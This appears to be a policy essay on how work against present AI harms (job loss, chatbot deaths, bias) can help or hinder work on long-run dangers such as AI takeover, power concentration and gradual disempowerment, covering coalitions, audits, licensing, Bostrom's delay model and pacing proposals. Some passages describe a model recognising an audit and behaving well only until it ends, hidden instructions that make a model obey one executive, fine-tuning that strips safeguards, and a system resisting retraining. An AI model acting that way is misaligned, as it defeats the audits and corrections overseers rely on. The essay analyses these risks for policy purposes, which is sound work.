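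## When does action on one problem help with the other?

Work on near-term harms and work on long-run dangers can help each other in four ways, which affects how a budget should be divided. The two problems may share a cause, or officials may be able to use the same tool on both. A policy that relieves hardship now may preserve political leverage that people will need later. Groups with different worries may together win a measure that none could win alone.

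### Attempts to bridge the two camps

In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that people concerned about the long term should care about current issues, because today's research, policies and partnerships could shape what happens later. They also argued that people concerned about the present could use the forecasts and contingency plans of those focused on the long term. Either benefit could exist without the other, so evidence for one is not evidence for both.

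Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, asked how the camps could cooperate without first settling their differences. They borrowed a concept from constitutional law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements suit urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute will not end soon. Their four candidate areas were norms for research that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. Limits on surveillance, for example, could appeal both to someone who dislikes commercial tracking and to someone who fears that one generation will use technology to impose its values on all later ones.

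Stix and Maas also looked at earlier technologies. Scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s stayed united on concrete policy goals, and their arguments helped lead to a treaty in 1972. Stix and Maas think nanotechnology researchers missed a chance to influence policy when they quarrelled in public in 2003. A few chosen cases can't show that unity determined the outcomes, but they make the proposal plausible.

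Sætra and Danaher applied the methods of corporate risk management to the question. A chemical company may face a spill this year and a long-run threat to its whole business, and competent managers plan for both. They can acknowledge a risk without spending money on it, by deciding to tolerate it for now. But Sætra and Danaher also distinguished evaluating a risk from the politics of discussing it, which explains why a shared assessment of the risks would not satisfy everybody. The linguist Emily Bender had called people who focus on existential risk "not natural allies" of those concerned about present harms. She objected partly to their power and their neglect of earlier critics, and estimating probabilities would not resolve that objection. Sætra and Danaher saw a slim chance that even such critics would cooperate on a few measures, such as audits of algorithms.

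### Shared causes

Market power, secrecy and competitive haste contribute to both problems. A dominant company can raise prices or hold down wages now, and its dominance might later give a few executives control over much of the economy's work. Secrecy stops applicants from learning why a program rejected them, and could stop legislators from learning whose orders a military system will follow. Haste leads companies to release chatbots before testing them on vulnerable users, and gives institutions less time to adapt to more capable systems.

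Legal liability works against secrecy and haste. Megan Garcia of Florida sued the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. Releasing a product early becomes more expensive if companies have to pay for such harm, and a lawsuit can force them to hand over internal documents. Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, expect liability for present harms to encourage careful testing in general. A company that sets up a testing department to avoid lawsuits over chatbots will still have that department when it trains a more powerful model.

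Liability does much less about the dangers of success. Courts compensate identifiable people for harm that has already happened, and nobody can sue over a slight decline in every voter's influence. A group that had used obedient AI to seize the state would also control the courts. Requiring several independent officials to approve orders to military AI would protect better against such a takeover, but it wouldn't help Garcia or a translator who has lost her clients. Problems that share a cause may therefore need different remedies.

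The argument from shared causes is stronger when applied to the stage of AI production at which a government intervenes. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that developers control the training data, the later adjustments and the safety techniques, so they are the ones who can correct a biased or dangerous model. A law that covers only the businesses using a finished model leaves both kinds of fault in the model.

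### Shared tools

The Great American AI Act is a convenient test because it combines several tools in one bill. *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (Samp, Tobey and colleagues) reports that the 269-page draft of June 2026 included outside audits of advanced AI developers, reporting duties, whistleblower protections and workforce measures. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Congress has been slow to act on such ideas. Over the summer, 11 AI bills cleared committee, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The White House moved faster on audits, setting a deadline of 31 December for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

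An auditor can check hiring software for bias by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. That test would not reveal whether a developer has secretly trained a model to obey its chief executive above everyone else. To find that out, the auditor would need training records, access to the model's inner workings, and some way of finding behaviour that might appear only after a rare instruction. Hiring audits would help with this second audit mostly by establishing a legal right of access, independence from the company, penalties for refusal, and a staff who have learned to recognise evasive answers. Much of this benefit is lost if the law grants access only to hiring products.

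Work on the two problems overlaps more in red teaming, where testers try to make a system misbehave. Tokson and colleagues note that the same exercise can check a model for toxic output and show how it behaves in unfamiliar situations, how easily people can manipulate it, and how much dangerous information it contains.

Incident reports help when something goes wrong on a particular day, such as a break-in by AI agents or a chatbot conversation that ends in a death. They are less useful against gradual disempowerment, which could proceed for decades without an incident that anyone would think to report.

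Whistleblower protection may be the most useful of these tools against power concentration, because a small group planning to seize power has to keep its plan secret. The same protection that lets an engineer safely report a discriminatory product can also cover reports of a hidden instruction in a military one. If each employee who knows about a plot has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one of 100 employees does so is 63% (1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>). If legal protection doubles each person's chance, the chance of at least one report rises to 87%. But if AI has replaced 90 of the 100 employees, the same protection raises it only from about 10% to 18%. Governments that want this benefit should therefore pass the law while companies still employ many people.

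Better labour statistics would help officials find displaced workers and, as Tawil argues, learn which forecast of AI's effects is coming true. The same surveys could also help detect gradual disempowerment early if they covered more than jobs. Layoff counts show who needs help, but not whether the state still depends on its citizens. To assess that, statisticians would have to track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages and the share of household income that comes from work. They could also record which public services could keep running if their AI systems failed. These additions would cost little, but their value would depend on whether someone had agreed in advance what to do if the numbers changed.

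### Preserving leverage

The theory of gradual disempowerment holds that firms and governments respond to ordinary people partly because they need their work. If so, some labour policies could protect people's political influence as well as their income. The table compares three such policies. Its judgements about people's later leverage come mostly from reasoning, since no country has yet automated most of its work.

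| Policy | Relief from hardship now | Political leverage later |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers | Fast, and available to people without a job or a union | Little, because the recipients depend on the state |
| Broad capital ownership | Slow, unless the stakes are very large | Moderate, if owners can vote their shares and rarely sell them |
| Worker bargaining rights | Good for people in unionised jobs, poor for people whom nobody hired | Strong while employers need workers, weak afterwards |

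Cash is the best of the three for a family that has just lost a wage, because a government can send it within weeks. It also gives people some independence, since a person with money in the bank can turn down a bad job or join a strike. But a government can cut the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. Politicians are wary of cutting it, but the governor roughly halved the 2016 payment when oil revenue fell.

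Broad ownership of AI companies would at first replace little of the income that displaced workers lose. Suppose AI companies and their suppliers become worth $30 trillion, as Amodei imagines, and the US government spreads a tenth of their stock equally among about 130 million households. Each household would own about $23,000 of stock, which would pay $920 a year at a 4% return. Replacing a $60,000 wage at that return would take $1.5 million per household, or about $195 trillion in all. Ownership could replace wages only if AI made capital far more valuable than it is today, so displaced workers would need another source of income in the meantime.

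Whether shares bring influence depends on the terms. Many Russians sold their early-1990s privatisation vouchers for very little, and ownership of large companies passed to a few people. A fund whose shares households can't sell would avoid this, but its managers would cast the votes unless the law gave that right to the households. Ownership also changes what people want. Mills Rodrigo (2026) observes in *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* that the financial futures of many union workers already depend on AI's success through the stock market. Citizens who live on AI dividends may be harder to ignore, but may also vote against safeguards that would lower those dividends.

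Bargaining rights give workers a say over how an employer uses AI, which neither cash nor a small shareholding does. The contract that ended the Writers Guild's 2023 strike, for example, stops studios from requiring writers to use AI. The weakness is that a strike works by stopping production. If a company normally takes in *R* dollars a day and AI can produce a share *a* of this without the strikers, each day of the strike costs the company

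*R* × (1 − *a*).

With *R* at $1 million, the daily cost falls from $900,000 when *a* is 0.1 to $100,000 when *a* is 0.9. Bargaining rights also do little for the young people who have borne most of the measured harm so far. Firms never hired them, so they have no employer to bargain with.

Workers who keep their leverage may not use it against AI's long-run dangers. Mills Rodrigo reports that datacentres have supported building workers in an otherwise shrinking market. Without datacentres, private spending on non-residential construction in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year before. One electricians' local in northern Virginia has taken on hundreds of new apprentices. A federation of 14 building unions formed a training partnership with OpenAI, and construction unions have fought state moratoriums on datacentres. *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight* (Nichols,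 2026) reports that AI companies and unions formed a group in September to promote standards for datacentres. These workers have bargaining power because AI companies need them, and they are sensibly using it to get work. By contrast, Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) reports that the president of the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, called the race to advance AI without protections "reckless and dangerous" at a press conference in April.

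The three policies complement one another. Cash can support people through the next few years while workers who can still strike use that power to get ownership on lasting terms.

### How rivals defeated the moratorium on state AI laws

Forming a coalition tests whether people with different worries can support the same measure. In May 2025, House Republicans put a provision into a budget bill that would have stopped US states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and three other organisations led a coalition of 77 groups against it (Common Sense Media, 2025).

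The opponents' reasons had little in common. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* collects some of them. The Teamsters, a large union, called the provision a disaster for working people. The conservative Institute for Family Studies feared losing laws against deepfake pornography. Amodei thought AI could change the world fundamentally within two years, so a ten-year ban without a federal plan would leave nobody able to act. Encode, a youth group that had co-sponsored California's 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, wrote about deepfakes and fraud. In *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*, a writer concerned about AI catastrophe thought Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was worrying about the wrong threats, such as child safety, but agreed with her that Congress should not stop states from doing a job it had failed to do itself.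 Agreeing on a policy for different reasons is very close to what Stix and Maas had proposed.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision. That margin overstates the coalition's strength, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, also voted to remove it. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) explains that Cruz had tied it to federal grants to meet the Senate's budget rules. Opponents then warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband fund, which gave governors a reason to object even if they had no view on AI. Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* reports that Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who first proposed the moratorium, thought Republican hostility to large technology companies had been decisive. Fear of the long-run dangers probably contributed only a little.

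The coalition also came close to splitting. Brown and O'Brien (2025), in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*, describe a compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years and exempted some laws protecting children and musicians. Blackburn negotiated it with Cruz, then withdrew over its wording. Cruz said the compromise would otherwise have passed easily. If he was right, some laws on two near-term concerns would have been exempt, while most state rules on employment and catastrophic risk would have stayed under threat. Allies who want a measure for different reasons can also accept different concessions in return for abandoning it.

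Even so, the result helped both causes. Later that year California enacted a law on catastrophic risk and another on companion chatbots, both of which the original ban would have stopped the state from enforcing. When supporters tried to add a similar ban to a defence bill in November, more than 250 organisations objected, according to Demand Progress' *250+ Orgs to Congress* (2025), and Congress left it out.

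Agreeing on what to enact has been harder than agreeing on what to block. In June 2026 Demand Progress and more than 130 other groups asked Congress to reject the Great American AI Act because it would weaken state enforcement. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, welcomed the draft as the long-awaited product of negotiations on a comprehensive safety bill. Someone who cares most about catastrophic risk might give up some state laws in exchange for federal audits, while a union that relies on those laws might not. Hashim and colleagues report that by December none of the three main bills on advanced AI overrode stronger state laws. Members of Congress had evidently come to see such overrides as politically risky, although it is hard to know how much the coalition influenced them.

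### The superintelligence statement and its successor

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 call for a pause, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories wanted a ban on developing AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks until scientists broadly agreed that such AI would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported developing it. The accompanying text listed concerns including human economic obsolescence, disempowerment, lost liberties and possible extinction.

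More than 800 people initially signed the petition for a ban on AI "superintelligence", including computer scientists, economists, artists and evangelical leaders as well as celebrities (O'Brien, *Prince Harry, Meghan Markle join with Steve Bannon and Steve Wozniak*, 2025). The petition did not lead to a ban. The institute's earlier pause letter had also failed to stop AI companies, as Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) pointed out.

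Even if governments had adopted the ban, it would have helped with some problems more than others. Existing translation software and chatbots would have stayed legal, so the ban would not have restored lost jobs, although a slower pace might have given workers more time to adjust. It would have done more to prevent AI takeover. Its effect on the dangers of success is less clear, because a system that met the condition of being safe and controllable could be the kind of obedient AI that a small group would want. Only the requirement of public support addresses that danger, and the statement does not explain who would measure the support or whether the public could later withdraw it.

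In March 2026 a wider alliance adopted *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). According to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's own announcement, the alliance's members wrote 33 principles in a series of workshops and ratified them in New Orleans. The declaration repeats the call for a ban on superintelligence and opposes AI monopolies and irreversible lock-in. It also calls for broad sharing of AI's gains, safety tests for chatbots, and liability for developers. Endorsers include the AFL-CIO's Tech Institute, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Institute for Family Studies, Public Citizen and Pause AI. Meredith Whittaker, whom Sætra and Danaher had listed among the critics of the 2023 warnings, signed as an individual, as did Stuart Russell and the labour economist David Autor.

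Whittaker's signature is modest evidence that the divide of 2023 was not permanent, and it fits Narayanan's view that the safety and ethics coalitions can benefit from each other. The declaration is also vague in the way that worried Stix and Maas. Everyone can support shared prosperity while disagreeing about whether it should come through cash, shares or wages. The Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the declaration, noted that the provisions on liability and competition still needed more detail. The American Federation of Teachers signed too, although it runs a training programme with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and its president opposes a national moratorium on datacentres. The signatories now share a platform, but they have not yet shown that they can agree on a bill that would cost some of them money.

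### Do today's fixes prepare anyone for later systems?

The strongest objection to this cooperation is that measures designed for current AI may fail on more capable AI while people continue to trust them. For example, a model might recognise an audit and behave well until it ends. Suppose one system in ten is dangerous, and an audit detects 90% of the dangerous ones without failing any safe ones. A system that passes then has about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the same audit detects only 20% of dangerous systems a few years later, that chance rises to about 8%. Officials who still assumed it was 1% would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than seven.

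Shallow laws on near-term harms, such as the age limits for chatbots that Trippenbach and colleagues mention, can reassure legislators in the same way. Loi and colleagues fear the reverse, that concern about extinction will override concern about present harms. In either case, one group can use the alliance to get what it wants and then lose interest in the other group's problem.

The best reply is that institutions need practice. A regulator has to hire specialists, learn how companies hide things, lose some court cases and get its powers corrected, all of which takes time. Tokson and colleagues add that legislators find it easier to amend an existing law than to write a new one. LawAI describes what can happen without such preparation. In 2026, the US government, apparently taken by surprise, acted against an AI company by improvising with legal powers not designed for advanced AI, and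 it gave the company no due process. Loi and colleagues have doubts about longtermism, but they also want today's decisions to leave behind institutions that can cope with whatever comes.

Practice on easy cases prepares people for hard ones only if the skills and powers carry over. An agency that only checks chatbots' age limits will learn little about supervising an army's AI. An agency that can demand training records, employ people who understand them and revise its tests without a new statute will learn much more, even if it starts with software that screens job applicants. Such an agency can also reduce false reassurance by issuing certificates that expire and list what the auditors did not examine. A certificate for screening software might state that the auditors compared scores across groups but did not look for hidden instructions.

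## When does action on one problem make the other worse?

Two policies can compete for a budget without otherwise harming each other, as when a government can't afford both wage insurance and audits of military AI. Other policies conflict however much money there is. For example, a rule that keeps powerful AI away from criminals also leaves it in fewer hands. In the terms of the earlier allocation example, such a rule has a negative spillover, which only a different design can reduce.

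### AI that obeys whoever controls it

Better intent alignment makes AI takeover less likely but can strengthen whoever controls the system, partly because the main alignment methods work for almost any set of goals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind those people preferred. In constitutional AI, another model does most of the judging by applying written principles. A developer can supply bad preferences or principles as easily as good ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that constitutional AI's developers admitted the method could make it "easier to train pernicious systems".

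Anyone who can chat with a model can try to talk it out of its restrictions, but retraining it requires a fine-tuning service or the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Editing its internal workings directly requires the weights, which usually only the developer has. The developer's staff, and any government able to coerce them, can therefore misuse a model in ways the public cannot. Safety training that stops customers from getting dangerous answers is little protection against people who can undo it.

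Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its operator's present goals, from dynamic alignment, in which they keep matching as the operator's goals change. Suppose a president wins an election honestly and later decides to cancel the next one. A dynamically aligned system would help cancel it, while a statically aligned system might stick to the president's original aims. But the statically aligned system would also stick to those aims if the president had good reasons to change course. Static alignment therefore makes misuse harder but misalignment more likely.

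The usual defence of alignment research is that an AI system nobody can control is more dangerous than one that somebody can. Friederich objects that aligned AI will serve its operators, whatever they want. That objection would no longer hold if developers aligned a system with everyone whose interests matter. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that such a system would stay that way, since anyone with the weights could retrain it to serve a smaller group.

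Developers could ease the conflict by training a system to refuse certain orders from everyone, including themselves. But safety researchers also want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct it or shut it down. A system that resists retraining by a dictator may also resist engineers who are fixing a mistake. One compromise would let any of several independent bodies switch the system off, but require all of them to agree before anyone changed its goals. Repairs would take longer, which seems acceptable for a system that runs an army but excessive for a customer-service chatbot.

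Many other measures reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's examples include less racing between developers, outside risk assessments, clearer liability, and checks on who is buying access. They conclude that such measures deserve more weight relative to narrow technical work. Their conclusion is persuasive where the likely misuser is a customer or a company, but less so where it is the government, which would probably appoint the assessors.

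### Licensing and open release

A licensing system requires developers to get permission before they train or release a powerful model. It gives officials a chance to stop a model that could help terrorists make a biological weapon, but it also protects the companies that already have licences. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, and half of revenue for a start-up that takes in $40 million.

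Open release has the opposite effects. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run it, study it or build a rival product, and independent researchers can look for faults without the company's permission. But nobody can recall the model if it proves dangerous, and a little further training can remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are uncertain about the overall effect, but they expect the two risks to require different choices in at least some realistic situations.

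Publishing a model's weights also spreads power less than it may seem to. A citizen who runs a few copies can't match a government that runs millions. Open release would weaken a monopoly on products much more than a monopoly on force, which would depend on chips, electricity and weapons. It therefore only partly protects against coups, and it still carries the full risk that a terrorist will use the model.

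Much of the political argument is about where licensing should start. Proposals often set a threshold in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. In October 2026, David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, objected to a draft safety bill that he said Anthropic had written. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that the bill treated models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOPs as frontier systems, and that Sacks warned it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable for companies truly at the frontier.

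His point about time is sound. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $16 million today will cost $1 million in eight years, and a fixed threshold will cover much smaller companies. Regulators could raise the threshold as the largest models grow. But a model doesn't become less dangerous when someone builds a larger one, so a model that can help design a pathogen is as dangerous at a start-up as at a large company.

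A better design would use computing power only to decide which models officials test, and would base restrictions on the results. The government could pay for small developers' tests so that the cost did not keep them out. Developers could publish the weights of models that passed, and offer customers and outside researchers supervised access, on equal terms, to models that failed. Supervised access would limit misuse without letting a developer choose who may compete with it. Officials could still refuse approval, so they would need to give public reasons for each refusal, and developers would need a right of appeal.

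### Bostrom's case against long delays

Slowing AI development gives workers time to retrain and governments time to prepare. It also delays whatever good AI would do. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares delay to postponing risky heart surgery. A patient who waits may get a safer operation but may die of the disease first. The disease stands for the existing causes of death, which kill about 170,000 people worldwide every day.

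His calculations concern only people who are already alive, and leave out future generations. He assumes that without superintelligence they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives an average of 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. With a chance *p* of failure, launching immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching if

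(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *p* below about 97%. Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable, because waiting might make the launch safer.

The timing model adds this possibility. Let *m*<sub>0</sub> be the yearly risk of death before superintelligence (1/40), *m*<sub>1</sub> the risk after a successful launch (1/1,400), and *k* the rate at which safety research reduces *p*. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

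*kp* + *m*<sub>1</sub> > *m*<sub>0</sub>(1 − *p*).

The left side is the fall in risk, plus a small term for the life people enjoy in the meantime. The right side is the chance of dying during the wait and missing a launch that would have succeeded. The two sides are equal when

*p* = (*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *k*).

If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, *k* is about 0.105 and the best time to launch is when *p* reaches 18.6%. Someone who starts with a 20% risk should wait about eight months, and someone who starts with 50% should wait 9.4 years. The table gives results from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* for this rate of progress, with and without a 3% yearly discount on future life.

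| Starting risk | Best delay, no discount | Best delay, 3% discount |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None |
| 20% | 8.1 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

Bostrom thinks safety research will go fastest just after developers have built AGI, when they can test the real system. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause comes after those five years and lasts only 3.6 months. He therefore favours moving quickly to AGI in many scenarios and pausing briefly before releasing it. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from an early release, because they have less time left or less to lose.

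Haggstrom, in *full speed ahead*, calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an example. The objection has force if the paper is a guide to policy, but Bostrom says it is not one on its own. How long a delay is justified depends largely on whose interests count. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable and propose a halt that could last decades. With a 10% starting risk and the same 10% annual progress, Bostrom's formula gives no delay. Under his mortality assumption, about 39% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year halt. Someone who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent could accept those deaths.

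The model also leaves out the dangers of success. In the model, a launch either kills everyone or gives everyone a long, healthy life, but a working system could also let a small group rule permanently. Suppose the 20% risk consists of a 10% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of such a dictatorship, which people consider as bad as death. If safety research and political reform each cut their part of the risk by 10% a year, the best delay is still about eight months. If only the safety research makes progress, the formula gives a best delay of zero, because waiting removes half as much risk while people die at the same rate. A pause helps against power concentration only if governments use the time to restrict what those who control advanced AI can do.

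### Who would set a slower pace?

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as very slow to act. Several proposals in 2026 would have slowed AI down to give them more time. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers had to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. He acknowledged that a slowdown could also delay AI's benefits. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

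In November, Amodei’s *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turned the idea into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators working inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the most advanced systems. Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

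OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a different proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in December that companies could easily game this measure, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

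Waits of 60 to 90 days would help testers more than workers. If each generation of models takes six months to build, adding a three-month wait to each would stretch four generations from two years to three. The extra year would be valuable to a regulator that is learning to test the models. It would help a displaced translator less, because employers could keep adopting existing models during the waits. The much longer halt that Scher and colleagues propose would also leave existing, safe AI in use, but they think it could help prevent mass unemployment by keeping more capable systems from arriving.

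Critics responded by alleging regulatory capture, in which companies shape regulation to suit themselves. Sacks used the term for Amodei's November plan, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial racing is dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's proposals were coolly received outside Anthropic.

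Saunders (2026) reports in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks had already told Amodei in September to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission. The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, also opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said companies were responsible for making AI safe. But a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. An agreement between rivals could solve this problem, though it might break competition law, and Saunders notes that the laboratories had asked for antitrust legislation. The same problem exists between countries. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

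The capture objection is a good reason not to let Amodei set the pace of AI development, but a weak reason to leave it unregulated. A mandatory wait lets other companies catch up if it applies only to those at the frontier, but preserves the leader's advantage if it applies to every company. A legislature worried about capture could therefore apply the wait only to models stronger than any already in use, fund inspectors through a levy on the largest developers, and bar companies from choosing the inspectors.

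Bostrom describes other ways a pause could backfire. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there is less public oversight and a higher risk of an AI-assisted coup. A government might keep the powerful apparatus it built to enforce the pause after the pause ends. A pause could also cause a recession, which would hurt the workers it was supposed to help, or become a permanent ban by default. Scher and colleagues accept that their own plan creates some routes to authoritarianism, though they think it creates fewer than the present course does. Their plan would put the United States and China in charge of an executive council and require anyone with more than 16 advanced chips (about $500,000 worth) to keep them in monitored facilities.

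A pause with an expiry date would reduce the risk of a permanent ban, since legislators would have to vote to continue it. Inspectors could apply the same rules to military and civilian projects. Governments could also keep approving medical uses of existing models while delaying stronger ones. These medical uses would save some of the lives in Bostrom's calculation, but not those that only a more capable system could save.

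### Relief and dependence

Cash payments help displaced workers quickly but give the government a hold over people who come to rely on them. That hold is stronger the less time a household could manage without the payments. A household that spends $4,000 a month, earns $2,000 and has $6,000 in savings can last three months after the payments stop. If nobody in the household has a job, it can last six weeks.

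Paying people who lose their jobs to AI could help a few owners of AI companies gain lasting political influence, because the government may depend on those companies for the money. Suppose three companies pay most of the taxes that fund the payments. If legislators propose to break up one of them, it can threaten to move its datacentres abroad, and millions of recipients have reason to take its side. If the companies paid people directly, recipients would not have a vote on the terms.

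Supporters of fast relief argue that people have to pay rent this month and that someone without food can hardly defend democracy. Amodei's support for taxing AI companies fits this view. Carvalho and Kulveit et al. are the main critics, for the reasons given earlier. Both sides could be right about different periods, because payments may make people freer while employers still need their work, and more dependent once employers no longer do.

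The design of a payment programme can weaken the payer's hold over recipients. A legislature can make payments a right that people can enforce in court, and require long notice before any cut. It can also forbid officials to attach conditions, so that nobody loses an income for joining a protest. Paying a year's support in advance would give every household time to resist a threat, but it would cost more at the start, and some people would spend the money too soon. A public fund that invests in many industries would make the payments less dependent on a few AI companies.

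### Protecting jobs at the expense of growth

A government could instead prevent job losses by restricting automation. Suppose an employee earns $60,000 a year and software could do the same work for $10,000. Protecting the job costs $50,000 a year in lost savings. If the worker could earn $45,000 elsewhere, the government could tax $15,000 of the savings to make up the lost pay, and $35,000 would remain. But if the worker can't find another job, the $50,000 saved doesn't cover the $60,000 in lost wages. Protection is therefore wasteful if new work is plentiful, as optimistic economists expect, and much easier to defend if it isn't.

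The losses also add up. If an economy grows by 2% a year instead of 3%, after ten years it is about 9% smaller than it would have been, and the government would have roughly 9% less tax revenue to spend on pensions, hospitals or displaced workers. Foreign competitors might also take the business, and then the jobs would disappear anyway.

Unions and others who defend job protection can reply that a displaced worker loses bargaining power as well as a wage. Faster growth would pay for more generous support but might leave recipients with less power to insist on it.

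Governments could limit this conflict by choosing which jobs to protect. A soldier or police officer can refuse an unlawful order, so keeping people in these posts guards against a coup even if machines are cheaper. People who write product descriptions provide no such safeguard, and wage insurance would help them and slow growth less than protecting their jobs would. For the many jobs in between, requiring employers to give workers a year's notice of automation would slow the change without stopping it.

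### Do urgent problems push out structural ones?

A government may also neglect long-run dangers because it keeps putting visible crises ahead of less visible structural risks. Sahoo (2026) calls this habit policy myopia and argues, in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, that it would both delay long-term work and gradually shift control from people to AI. In Sahoo's account, AI systems that select information to hold people's attention make the habit worse. Each crisis pulls money and experts out of prevention. Officials then hand more decisions to AI because it is faster, and lose the skill to challenge it. Eventually people still vote, but AI systems make the decisions that matter, using values that people can no longer revise.

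If this were right, a government could harm its long-run prospects by responding to each wave of layoffs, even if every response helped the workers concerned. Competition for staff and money would do permanent damage, because the people who knew how to plan ahead would have left.

Sahoo's model tracks *C*, the ability of human institutions to challenge and change what AI recommends:

*C*<sub>t+1</sub> = *C*<sub>t</sub> × (1 − *δD*<sub>t</sub> − *αU*<sub>t</sub>).

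*D* is the share of decisions that officials leave to AI, and *U* is 1 in years when they do not use their own judgement and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets *δ* at 0.08 and *α* at 0.09. If officials delegate everything and never practise using their own judgement, they lose 17% of their remaining ability each year and have about 6% left after 15 years. *D* rises as AI makes crises more prominent and as *C* falls, so a fall in *C* leads to more delegation, which lowers *C* further.

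With these figures, Sahoo finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years. Other values give anywhere from 8 to 50 years. Ordinary safeguards, such as a formal right to contest AI decisions, delay the loss by 5 to 10 years but do not prevent it. The endpoint never changes, which Sahoo takes as a sign that the result is robust.

The equation largely guarantees that endpoint. The number in brackets can never be greater than 1, so human ability can fall or stay level but can't rise. The equation has no term for a government hiring experts, training staff or taking decisions back from AI. Changing *δ* and *α* therefore shows how fast the decline goes, but gives little evidence about whether it would happen. Sahoo also treats the prominence of crises as external to the model, although politicians and companies can manufacture outrage or calm it.

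The chosen rates come from studies of quite different situations, including outsourced manufacturing and private prisons. *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, one source for how quickly unused expertise fades, is about remembering words for a short time, so it is no guide to how quickly a finance ministry loses the ability to forecast a recession.

Sahoo does offer some evidence about a real government, from US federal budgets. Spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, in constant dollars, and never recovered after the financial crisis. Sahoo says this was a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending. That cannot be correct, because $150 billion is 86% of about $174 billion, and the federal government spent roughly $2.7 trillion in 2007. The percentages may refer only to the programmes that Sahoo classified as prevention or crisis response.

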